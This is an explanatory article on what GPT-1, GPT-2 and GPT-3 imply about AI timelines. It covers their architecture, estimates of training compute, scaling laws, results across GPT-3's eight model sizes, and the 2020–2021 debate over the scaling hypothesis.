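# GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 as evidence about AI timelines

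## The three models and the question they are used to answer

GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 are language models, neural networks that predict text, which the AI company OpenAI presented between June 2018 and May 2020. An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach some stated level. Some forecasters mean human-level performance at most work, while others mean transformative AI, which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The three models became part of the debate over timelines because their abilities improved while their architecture (the kinds of layers in the network and how they connect) stayed nearly the same. GPT-1 needed further training on labelled examples before it did any particular task well. Two years later, GPT-3 could answer trivia questions, translate and add three-digit numbers after a few examples typed before the question.

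In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), its announcement of GPT-2, OpenAI called the model "a direct scale-up of GPT" and expected performance on many tasks to rise further with more computing and more data. If a known design improves when people enlarge it, then progress depends on money, chips and text, which forecasters can count and extrapolate. They can't get a date from spending trends if progress depends on ideas that nobody has had yet. What the three models imply about timelines therefore depends heavily on how much of the difference between GPT-1 and GPT-3 came from size.

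### How the models work

All three models are trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it: p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂), and so on. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers whose count is the usual measure of its size, to give higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those tokens' probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Lower is better for both. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 20 equally likely words. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports a perplexity of 35.8 for GPT-2 and 20.5 for GPT-3 on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text older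 than the modern web. Nobody programs in a task such as translation, but training can favor learning it, because a model that can translate is better at predicting a page that quotes an English sentence and then introduces the French version.

The network that computes these probabilities is a Transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-1, 12,288 in GPT-3), and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part computes a query, a key and a value from every token's vector. It multiplies a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, divides by the square root of the key's length, and converts the results into weights that sum to one. The output is the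 weighted average of the values, or softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. This lets information from a noun reach a pronoun many words later. The feed-forward part transforms each token's vector separately, through an inner layer four times as wide. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *The Annotated GPT-2*, a tutorial that rebuilds the smallest GPT-2, implements one such layer in under a hundred lines of code.

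Because every layer has the same form, the size of a GPT model depends almost entirely on the number of layers n and the width of the vectors d. Each layer has about 4d² parameters in attention and 8d² in the feed-forward part, so the total is about 12nd². For GPT-3, this formula gives 12 × 96 × 12,288², or 174 billion. For GPT-1 it gives 85 million, and nearly all of the remaining 32 million parameters are in the table that turns tokens into vectors.

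### Specifications and training compute

*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues) gives the figures for GPT-1, and *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives those for GPT-2. Context length is the number of tokens the model can take into account at once.

| | GPT-1 (June 2018) | GPT-2 (February 2019) | GPT-3 (May 2020) |
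|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 117 million | 1,542 million | 175 billion |
| Layers | 12 | 48 | 96 |
| Context length | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Training text | BooksCorpus: over 7,000 unpublished books | WebText: 8 million web pages linked from Reddit, 40 GB | Filtered Common Crawl, a larger WebText, two book collections, English Wikipedia |
| Tokens | About 1 billion, repeated 100 times (estimate) | About 10 billion (estimate); number of passes unknown | 300 billion, from a pool of 499 billion |
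| Training compute | About 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (estimate) | No official figure; roughly 0.7 to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP | About 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Main test | Fine-tuning on each task | Zero-shot | Zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that keeps a database of AI models, sets out the usual shortcut. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, which makes two operations. Working backwards through the network to find out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, so the sum is six operations per parameter per token:

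compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

For GPT-3, this is 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. A petaflop/s-day, the other common unit, is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

The same rule works for GPT-1, given an estimate of its token count. Radford and colleagues describe their corpus as about the size of another that holds roughly a billion words, and they trained on it 100 times over. The model therefore processed something like 100 billion tokens, and the run took about 0.8 petaflop/s-days of compute.

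GPT-2's training compute is harder to estimate, because OpenAI never published it. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a note reposted by Willison (2026) that training used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours and cost about $43,000. Each chip peaks at about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so at the 30 to 50% utilisation that Epoch AI considers typical of large runs, the total comes to between 0.7 and 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Another estimate starts from the 40 gigabytes of training data, which is about 10 billion tokens at four bytes a token. One pass over them takes about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The number of passes is unknown, but twenty would take 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Because these estimates differ by a factor of two or more, any single precise number for GPT-2 is a guess, though the order of magnitude is more certain. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* puts GPT-1 and GPT-2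 below 10²³ FLOP and GPT-3 above it.

From GPT-1 to GPT-3, parameters grew about 1,500-fold and compute about 4,500-fold. The number of tokens processed grew only about threefold, but the amount of distinct text grew much more, because GPT-1 made a hundred passes over the same books and GPT-3 made less than one pass over most of its material.

### What changed in the architecture

Radford and colleagues list their departures from GPT-1 in a single paragraph, and Brown and colleagues name one exception to their statement that GPT-3 has the architecture of GPT-2. Together with the longer context, the documented changes are these:

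- GPT-2 has layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers passing through the network to a common range, at the input of each attention and feed-forward part. GPT-1 followed the original Transformer, with normalisation after each part.
- GPT-2 has one further normalisation after the last block.
- In GPT-2 the starting weights of the residual layers, whose output the network adds back to their input, are smaller by a factor of 1/√N, where N is the number of such layers.
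- The vocabulary grew from about 40,000 entries to 50,257, and its tokens consist of bytes, so that the model can represent any string of characters.
- The context doubled from 512 to 1,024 tokens in GPT-2, and doubled again in GPT-3.
- GPT-3 alternates between layers with full attention and layers with sparse attention, in which each token draws only on a band of nearby tokens. This saves computation.

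Most of these changes are routine engineering, though they are partly connected to the models' size. The smaller starting weights compensate for the larger number of layers whose outputs add up, and sparse attention reduces the computation needed for a long context. It would be hard to call any of these adjustments a new idea about language or reasoning, but someone who places great importance on design could argue that they helped make a 96-layer network practical.

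A training batch is the text the network processes between two updates of its parameters. Batch size also grew, from about 33,000 tokens for GPT-1 to half a million for GPT-2 and 3.2 million for GPT-3.

### What changed in the text and the tests

OpenAI trained GPT-1 on novels in genres including adventure, fantasy and romance. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues wanted text that people had vetted and that contained natural examples of many tasks, so they collected the pages linked from posts on Reddit, a discussion site, that had earned at least three points of "karma" from other users. They removed Wikipedia because many tests draw on it. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues started with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes by keeping documents that resembled high-quality reference texts and removing near-duplicates. They then added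 other sources and chose by hand how heavily to weight each one. The pages from Reddit links make up under 4% of the available tokens but 22% of the training mix, while Common Crawl makes up 82% of the available tokens but only 60% of the mix. Each generation had more varied text than the last, and OpenAI had put work into choosing it. Some of the gain must be due to that work, but comparing one generation with the next cannot show how much.

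The way the models were tested also changed. Radford and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-1, meaning they trained it further on labelled examples of each task before testing it on that task. They looked at its behaviour without fine-tuning only in a side analysis. GPT-2 was tested zero-shot, with no examples and no further training. GPT-3 was tested in three ways, none of which changed its parameters: zero-shot, with only an instruction; one-shot, with one worked example in the prompt; and few-shot, with typically 10 to 100.

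These differences can outweigh the differences between models. On the Story Cloze test, which asks for the right ending to a short story, GPT-1 scored 86.5% after fine-tuning. GPT-3, with 1,500 times as many parameters, scored 83.2% zero-shot and 87.7% few-shot. Its few-shot score was only about one percentage point higher than GPT-1's, but it needed no fine-tuning. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, format changed the score of a single model. GPT-2 rose from 52.7% to 63.2% when Radford and colleagues filtered out common words that could not end a sentence, and GPT-3 rose from 76.2% to 86.4% when it was given examples. Each change in format added about ten points, compared with the 13 points between GPT-2 with its filter and GPT-3 with no examples.

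Some test questions also remained in GPT-3's training text. Brown and colleagues tried to remove them, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. In their own analysis, they found little effect on most tests, and they withheld or flagged the results they suspected were affected.

The improvement between generations is real. On CoQA, a set of questions about a given passage, the zero-shot score rose from 55 out of 100 for GPT-2 to 81.5 for GPT-3. But comparisons between generations don't isolate the effect of size, because the training text, the training settings and often the test also changed. Comparisons within a generation do this much better. Radford and colleagues trained four sizes of GPT-2 on the same WebText data, from 117 million parameters, the same as GPT-1, to 1,542 million, and accuracy on LAMBADA rose from 46.0% to 63.2%.

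### Four questions

People bring the series to bear on four questions, and an answer to one of them is often mistaken for an answer to another.

Experiments can settle whether scale improves results by comparing models that differ in size and little else. The results are usually summarized as a scaling law, a fitted formula that gives the loss as a function of parameters, data or compute. The question was still open when GPT-3 appeared. Critics had pointed to a gain of only 1.5 points on LAMBADA from doubling model size and concluded that using ever more hardware and data was the wrong path. Brown and colleagues cited these critics and disagreed with them.

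The scaling hypothesis is the much stronger claim that enlarging known architectures, with more data and compute, will lead all the way to general intelligence. Falling loss does not establish this, because loss measures how well a model predicts text, not which abilities come with better prediction or whether some never do. The main rival explanation of progress is algorithmic progress, which means getting better results from the same training compute by improving the architecture, the training procedure or the use of the compute. Researchers express it as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an innovation cuts the compute needed for a given result. Post-training also complicates explanations of progress. It follows the next-token stage and uses, for instance, human ratings or problems with checkable answers, and the original GPT-2 and GPT-3 had none of it.

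A third dispute is over whether AI progress is gradual or comes in jumps. Loss can fall smoothly while a particular skill improves suddenly, so the answer depends on what one measures and whether one plots it against compute or time. The underlying concern is takeoff speed, which is how fast AI would go from roughly human level to far beyond it. This is separate from when AI arrives, so one can consistently expect a late arrival and a fast takeoff, or the reverse.

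Even someone who accepts that scale improves results, that it is enough and that progress is smooth can't yet say when AI will reach a given level. Predicting a date requires choosing a target level, estimating the compute needed to reach it, and forecasting how fast compute and algorithms will improve. The three models give at most a rate of improvement for part of that calculation. They also come from a two-year period in which training compute grew several thousandfold, and forecasters can't simply assume that pace continued afterward.

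## The eight sizes of GPT-3, an experiment on size alone

GPT-3 is the largest of eight models that Brown and colleagues trained for the same paper. The smallest has 125 million parameters, slightly more than GPT-1, and the sizes in between are 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion and 13 billion. Every model was trained on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of text, had the same context of 2,048 tokens and took the same tests. The other things that changed between GPT-2 and GPT-3 are therefore the same for all eight models, so a difference in score between two of them is much better evidence of the effect of size than a difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

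Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had found that loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow. Brown and colleagues included the smaller models to test whether the curve continued beyond the sizes in that paper, and whether scores on actual tasks would improve as loss fell.

### What varied besides size

Two training settings changed from model to model. Batch size rose from half a million tokens for the smallest models to 3.2 million for the largest. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, fell from 6 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.6 × 10⁻⁴. Every model trained on 300 billion tokens, so larger batches meant fewer updates, from about 600,000 for the smallest model to 94,000 for the largest. These differences are a fairly minor problem for the comparison, because larger models can typically use larger batches and need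 a smaller learning rate, so identical settings would have put some of the models at a disadvantage.

A bigger problem for interpreting the experiment is that compute grew in proportion to size. By the six-operations rule, the smallest model took about 2.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, and the largest, with 1,400 times as many parameters, took 1,400 times as much. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of more parameters from the benefit of more compute. With the compute used for GPT-3, OpenAI could have trained the 13-billion-parameter model on about 4 trillion tokens, but the family includes no such model. "Size alone" here means size together with the compute it requires, at a fixed amount of text.

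The sizes are also unevenly spaced. Up to 13 billion parameters, each model is between 1.7 and 2.8 times as large as the one before it, but the last is 13 times as large.

### Scores across the eight sizes

The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the few-shot setting. Each prompt contained 15 worked examples for LAMBADA, 20 for HellaSwag, 50 for addition and 100 for reversed words.

| Parameters | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Reversed words |
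|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 22.0 | 33.5 | 2.0 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 350 million | 40.4 | 43.1 | 4.1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 760 million | 63.2 | 51.3 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 1.3 billion | 57.0 | 54.9 | 4.5 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 2.7 billion | 78.1 | 62.9 | 8.9 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 6.7 billion | 79.1 | 67.3 | 11.9 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 13 billion | 81.3 | 71.3 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 0.42 |
| 175 billion | 86.4 | 79.3 | 100.0 | 80.4 | 0.44 |

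HellaSwag is the clearest case of a smooth gain. A model must choose the best ending to a story or a set of instructions, and the test's makers selected questions that are hard for language models and easy for people, who get 95.6% right. The score rose with every step up in size, but the gain per doubling fell from an average of 5.6 points below 13 billion parameters to about 2 points above that size. The few-shot score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, also rose at every step, from 7.0% to 71.2%.

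On LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's last word, accuracy rose smoothly or irregularly with model size depending on the prompt. With no examples (zero-shot), it was 42.7% for the smallest model, 63.6% at 1.3 billion parameters, 72.5% at 13 billion and 76.2% at 175 billion. With a few examples (few-shot), it dipped at 1.3 billion and then jumped 21 points. The few-shot prompts present the task as filling in a blank, and smaller models did worse with that format than without it. The examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 21 points and raised the largest model's by ten. Much of the irregularity probably comes from whether a model could use the examples at all, an ability that itself grew with size. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster with size than zero-shot scores did.

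Accuracy at addition improved mostly at the largest model sizes. For each type of sum, Brown and colleagues generated 2,000 random problems and accepted only exact answers. Models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, more than fifty times as many as the smallest, got under 1% of three-digit sums right. The 13-billion model got 8.4% right and the 175-billion model 80.4%. A line fitted to the first six scores would have predicted a score near zero for the largest model.

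Memorisation is unlikely to explain the correct answers. A search of the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions, written in two common ways, found only 17 of them. The wrong answers also often contained errors such as failing to carry a one, which suggests that the model was attempting the calculation.

The model size at which addition scores rise is less certain than the table suggests. With one example in the prompt, the 13-billion model got 73.0% of two-digit sums and 15.4% of three-digit sums right, compared with 55.5% and 8.4% with fifty examples. GPT-3 has no size between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the scores can't show whether three-digit addition improved steadily over that interval or all at once. Whether such gains count as jumps is a separate dispute, which depends partly on the all-or-nothing scoring.

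Some tasks fall between these patterns. When the models had to remove random symbols inserted between the letters of a word, scores rose from 0.1% for the smallest model to 6.6% at 2.7 billion parameters, 27.3% at 13 billion and 67.2% for the largest. This curve bends upward but has no long flat stretch.

Increasing the model's size barely helped with reversed words, a task where it is given "stcejbo" and should produce "objects". The largest model got fewer than one in 200 right, even after a hundred examples. Part of the reason may be that the model receives tokens, which average about 0.7 of a word, and has to have learned how each token is spelled before it can reverse a word. That doesn't explain the result on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4% few-shot, no better than guessing, and several rewordings of the prompt did not help. On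 the third and hardest round of ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the smaller models stayed near the chance level of 33% and the largest reached about 40%. That might be the start of a late gain, but a single result isn't enough to tell.

Brown and colleagues also measured whether people could tell the models' writing from a journalist's. About 80 participants per model judged news articles of around 200 words. They identified the smallest model's articles correctly 76% of the time, the 13-billion-parameter model's 55% of the time and GPT-3's 52% of the time, where guessing would average 50%. The decline was uneven (61% at 350 million parameters, 68% at 760 million), as expected with samples this small.

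### GPT-2 and a GPT-3 of about the same size

With these models, the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 can also be split into two steps. The first is from GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, to GPT-3 XL, which is slightly smaller at 1.3 billion. Any difference between these two comes from the newer text, the training and the longer context. The second step is from GPT-3 XL to the 175-billion-parameter model, and that difference comes from size. GPT-3 XL took about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, compared with a rough estimate of 0.7 to 2 × 10²¹ for GPT-2, so the first step needed little extra compute by the standards of this series. The 175-billion model took 135 times as much compute as GPT-3 XL.

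The subtraction is valid only if both papers ran the same test in the same way, which is less common than you would expect from the shared test names.

| Test | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | GPT-3 XL, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | Do the versions match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd, zero-shot | 70.7 | 76.9 | 88.3 | Yes |
| CoQA, zero-shot | 55 | 65.3 | 81.5 | Same task; the method of producing answers may differ |
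| LAMBADA, zero-shot | 52.7, or 63.2 with a word filter | 63.6 | 76.2 | Probably only with the unfiltered score |
| Natural Questions | 4 | 4.4 with no examples, 9.7 with 64 | 14.6 with no examples, 29.9 with 64 | Depends on the prompt |

Winograd allows the closest comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-3. It consists of 273 sentences, each with an ambiguous pronoun, and the model has to work out which noun the pronoun refers to. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* reports a score of 70.7% for GPT-2, and Brown and colleagues used the same scoring method for GPT-3. The newer text and training therefore added 6.2 percentage points at about equal size, and the 135-fold increase in size added another 11.4.

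The test has only 273 questions, so 6.2 points is about 17 answers. The standard error of that difference is nearly 4 points, so chance could explain much of it. The effect of size, however, is more than three standard errors from zero. Some of the test sentences were also in GPT-3's training text, but this apparently had only a small effect on the score.

The gain on CoQA, which asks questions about a given passage, splits similarly, with 10 points at equal size and 16 from the increase in size. But Brown and colleagues generated free-form answers with beam search, which keeps several candidate answers while the model writes, and a different search method can change a score by itself.

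On LAMBADA, GPT-3 XL's gain over GPT-2 depends on which GPT-2 score is used. The right one is probably the unfiltered 52.7%, because Brown and colleagues describe word filters as an earlier, partial remedy, which suggests that their zero-shot score does without one. The gain at equal size is then 11 points, nearly as large as the 12.6 points from size. Against the 63.2% that Radford and colleagues got with a word filter, the gain is only 0.4 points, which would suggest that new data and training achieved nothing. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, GPT-2's 4% is either level with GPT-3 XL's score or less than half of it, depending on how many examples the prompt should contain.

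On the tests that allow a comparison, size made the larger contribution, but not the only one. The split might differ if the contributions were measured in the other order, because better text could help a large model more or less than a small one. Fine-tuning was another way to get a high score. A separate model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 75.4% on HellaSwag after fine-tuning on the task, more than the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored with examples in its prompt.

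### The scaling laws behind the prediction

A test score depends on the task and the prompt, but loss does not, and its relation to size is much more regular. Kaplan and colleagues measured it on a wide range of Transformers, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, that they trained on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of an extended version of GPT-2's web text. They found that loss follows a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the other two are not the bottleneck:

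- parameters: L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076
- training tokens: L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095
- compute: L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, with C in petaflop/s-days

N leaves out the table that turns tokens into vectors, which makes the pattern cleaner. The constants in the numerators depend on the vocabulary and have no deeper meaning. The exponents matter because they determine how much the loss falls when the input grows by a given factor. In a power law, that percentage drop is the same from any starting point. Doubling the parameters, for example, multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a drop of about 5%.

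The GPT-2 models provide a rough check of the law. Radford and colleagues report that perplexity on the Penn Treebank fell from 65.9 for the smallest GPT-2 to 35.8 for the largest. The loss therefore fell from 4.19 to 3.58, or 15%. The largest model is about 17 times the size of the smallest, excluding the token table, and the law predicts a 20% fall for that increase. The agreement is reasonable, given that neither fit used this text collection.

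With the compute exponent of 0.050, using ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. The exponent usually given for GPT-3's own training curve, 0.048, gives a reduction of 10.5%, so "ten times the compute for about 10% less loss" is a fair summary of either fit. The same step looks larger in perplexity. Reducing a loss of 3.0 by 11% lowers perplexity from 20 to about 14.5. Even so, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^(1/0.050), or 2²⁰).

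Kaplan and colleagues also tested how much the network's design mattered by varying the number of layers, the width and the number of attention heads while keeping the total number of parameters the same. The loss changed by only a few percent. A network with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of a network with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. Only networks with extreme shapes or fewer than two layers fell clearly off the curve.

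This result covers only variations of the Transformer. The same paper also compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older recurrent design that reads a text token by token and carries a running summary forward. LSTMs did as well on tokens near the beginning of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where the relevant information may lie hundreds of tokens back. The choice between the two designs therefore affected performance more than adjusting the Transformer's proportions did. This supports the claim that, once people had the Transformer, they could make a lot of progress by enlarging it. It doesn't suggest that enlarging LSTMs would have worked equally well, and it can't show whether some later design would beat the Transformer by a similar margin.

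Brown and colleagues then extended the compute curve by two orders of magnitude and saw at most a slight departure from it. The curve came from models no larger than GPT-2, so it could have failed for larger ones.

Still, the law doesn't predict when a model will be able to do a particular task. C is a number of operations, and the formula doesn't depend on when they are performed. L is an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with arithmetic or with anything an employer would pay for. Extrapolating the curves to a date for human-level performance would also require converting loss to ability, and the eight models show how unreliable that conversion is. As loss fell smoothly, scores rose steadily on HellaSwag, mostly in the largest models on addition, and hardly at all on reversed words.

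### Later corrections and the limits of the range

Kaplan and colleagues used their fits to recommend how to divide compute between model size and training text. In their fits, the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the amount of text only as C^0.27, so ten times the compute should be used to train a model about five times as large on about twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the development of very large models such as GPT-3 to this advice, and Brown and colleagues say they followed it in training much larger models on fewer tokens. Their 2.7-billion-parameter model was almost ten times the size of RoBERTa-Large, a well-known language model of 2019, but took about the same compute to train.

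Even by the 2020 fits, 300 billion tokens may have been too few for the largest model. The paper's rule of thumb is that avoiding a penalty from limited data takes about 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens, or 150 billion for the 13-billion model and about a trillion for GPT-3. The rule is only a rough guide, because it describes repeated training on a fixed body of text and is extrapolated here a hundredfold beyond its data. Still, it suggests that the table's result for the largest model understates what 175 billion parameters could do with enough text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers went further, concluding from their work on a model called Chinchilla that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion.

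The formula itself also changed. Kaplan's version lets the loss fall towards zero as models grow, which can't be right, because even a perfect model could not predict every next word. Kaplan and colleagues knew this and wrote that the trend must flatten eventually, but saw no sign of it in their data. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) sets out the form that replaced it in 2022:

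L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss of an ideal model, which reflects the unpredictability of text. The second term is the error from having a finite network, and the third is the error from training on a finite amount of text. Only these two terms shrink with scale. The rule that ten times the compute cuts loss by 10% is therefore a good description when loss is far above E, but the percentage must fall as loss approaches E.

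None of these revisions affects the comparison among the eight models. The text and the tests stayed the same from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and size and the compute that came with it produced large gains on many tests, including some on which models fifty times larger than the smallest had shown next to nothing. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021), a summary of an October 2020 workshop on GPT-3, reports one participant's remark that the growth of abilities with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". That description fits the loss curve far better than the addition scores. Several participants expected the trends to continue in models much larger than GPT-3, but the meeting left open whether scale would lead to causal reasoning, symbolic manipulation and common sense,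 or whether those would need different techniques. The results from the eight models cannot settle that question, because they stop at 175 billion parameters.

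## The 2020 argument that no further breakthrough was needed

In July 2020 orthonormal, a pseudonymous member of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk, suggested in a post called "Developmental Stages of GPTs" that transformative AI might need "zero more cognitive breakthroughs" and that "GPT-6 or GPT-7 might do it". *10/50/90% chance of GPT-N Transformative AI?*, a follow-up question on the same forum, quotes both phrases and asks how soon that would be. One respondent put the chance of transformative AI before 2025 at 90% if orthonormal was right about GPT-6 or GPT-7 and someone built a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 within months. That figure makes sense only if "might do it" is read as "will do it". Nobody built such a model in that time, so the forecast was never tested.

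Version numbers are also a poor unit for forecasts because model size doesn't grow by a fixed factor between versions. Parameters grew 13-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and 113-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3. GPT-6 would have about 400 trillion parameters if each of the next three versions grew 13-fold, and about 250 quadrillion if each grew 113-fold.

### The four steps

The fullest statement of the reasoning behind such forecasts comes from someone who rejects it. nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, an unfinished draft by the blogger also known as nostalgebraist, breaks the enthusiasts' case into four steps:

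1. Loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data, and this takes no new ideas, except perhaps in hardware.
2. Loss could fall all the way to the entropy of text, the unpredictability that remains once a model has captured every pattern.
3. A model that had captured every pattern would have a large share of all human abilities, because text includes advanced mathematics, debates between economists and translations between any two languages.
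4. Each increase in scale that developers can afford makes the models noticeably more intelligent.

The nearly unchanged architecture of the three GPT models supports the first step. Steps two and three describe a limit but not how far away it is. The limit matters for forecasts made today if a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times the compute, but not if it takes 10¹⁰⁰ times. The abilities people care about might also depend on the last small reductions in loss toward the entropy of text. So the fourth step has to connect the theory to a forecast, and its main support in 2020 was that GPT-3 seemed more intelligent than GPT-2. nost accepts the first three steps but disputes the fourth.

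### Why better prediction might require understanding

The third step needs its own argument, since predicting words and understanding the world look like different things. The best-known argument is in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that Gwern, a pseudonymous independent writer, began in May 2020 and has revised since. Under his strong version of the hypothesis, ever larger networks develop ever more sophisticated behaviour because that is the easiest way to do well on varied data. He attributes a weak version to the AI company DeepMind. On that view, researchers still have to invent the right algorithm for each function of the brain, which they can then scale up, and the work would take perhaps another decade or two.

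Gwern describes training as a descent through levels of loss, measured here in bits per character:

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has picked up |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: every byte is equally likely |
| About 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling, punctuation and which words exist |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to occur together |
| About 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
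| 1 to 2 | Pronouns and genre, so that a few sentences at a time sound human |
| About 0.7 | Gwern's figure for people doing the same task |

As a model's loss falls, each further improvement is smaller but corrects a more serious error. A model that chooses between "he" and "she" at random has a loss less than 0.02 bits per character higher than one that always gets the pronoun right. Declaring a character dead ten sentences after calling him alive adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. By this reasoning, a good model falls short of a human reader largely in its grasp of causality, logic and other people's intentions, because it has already learned everything easier. Gwern argues that if a model could predict the next character of every text as well as a person, it could replace people in any job that consists of writing text.

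A model might instead reach a low loss by memorising, but Gwern argues that memorising is efficient only at first. A table of tens of thousands of sums may take up no more of a network than a general method for adding, so early in training the network can end up using the table. But web text contains far too many sums for any table, and eventually the general method can predict them using less of the network. The signs that GPT-3 was calculating its sums rather than recalling them fit this account quite well.

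Gwern did not find the argument convincing by itself. He compared it to a magic trick and listed ways it could fail in practice. Learning to reason might take more text than exists, or models too large to build. The architecture might be unable to handle abstraction, or a model might keep absorbing facts forever because facts reduce the loss more than reasoning does. GPT-3's success changed his mind. From other large models of the time, he had suspected that the scaling curves were starting to bend and that growth beyond 100 billion parameters would be hard to justify. When the curves didn't bend, he argued for models with trillions of parameters, at an estimated 10 to 100 million dollars each, compared with about 5 million for GPT-3.

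He acknowledged that, as far as he knew, nobody had quantitatively predicted where on the curves these abilities would appear, and that nobody could say which ones the next reduction in loss would bring.

### Checking the loss figures

Gwern supported the fourth step with numbers. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. Another thousandfold increase in compute would reduce it by about 30% more, to 1.24, and he asked what abilities that would add.

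The first comparison mixes two units. Gwern got 3.3 from GPT-2's perplexity of about 10 by taking the logarithm to base 2. He got 1.73 from the curve that Brown and colleagues fitted to their models, 2.57 × C^−0.048 with C in petaflop/s-days, which uses natural logarithms. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so the loss fell by about 25%. That agrees with the curve itself, which predicts a fall of 22 to 25% for the 160- to 450-fold increase in compute between the two models. (The two figures also come from different collections of text, so neither percentage is exact.)

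The correction helps Gwern's case. On his figures, the next thousandfold increase would bring a much smaller improvement than the last one. In consistent units, it would bring a slightly larger improvement, 28% compared with 25% for the last. This projection ignores the minimum below which the loss cannot fall, which would make the next improvement smaller.

Gwern's human benchmark is less secure. A loss of 1.73 per token is 2.5 bits, or roughly 0.6 bits per character at four characters to a token, which is already below the 0.7 he gives for people. Yet he thought that even a loss of 1.24 would fall short of human level. The comparison is loose, because web pages repeat a lot of stock text and Claude Shannon's 1951 experiments, in which people guessed the next letter, gave anything from 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. But if the conversion is even roughly right, a model can match people's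 average while failing at things they find easy, because better predictions of names, facts and set phrases can offset worse ones where reasoning is needed. Gwern's condition that a model match a person on every text is much stricter, and a falling average can't show that a model is close to meeting it.

### Were the models becoming more intelligent?

GPT-3 scored higher than GPT-2 on nearly everything, which seems to support the fourth step, but nost objects that those scores don't measure ability alone. Training teaches a model to continue a text as its writer would have, mistakes included, so a wrong answer may mean only that the prompt resembled text in which wrong answers occur. A right answer requires both the ability to do the task and a correct guess about what the prompt calls for. Larger models improve at both, and people tend to credit the whole gain to ability.

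For example, the blogger janus repeated OpenAI's test of translation from French to English and found that, in many of the failures when the prompt had no examples, the model had produced a blank line or more French rather than a bad translation. Once it did attempt a translation, examples seemed to add little. That makes sense, since nobody could learn French from 100 pairs of sentences, so the model must have learned it in training.

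nost would rather test models the way biologists test a mouse, by putting food at the end of the maze. For a language model this means fine-tuning, which removes any doubt about what the task is. BERT-Large, a Google model of 2018 with about one five-hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, did about as well after fine-tuning as GPT-3 did from a prompt on most of the tasks in OpenAI's paper. Either GPT-3 had far more ability than its prompts revealed, or a 500-fold increase in size had added very little.

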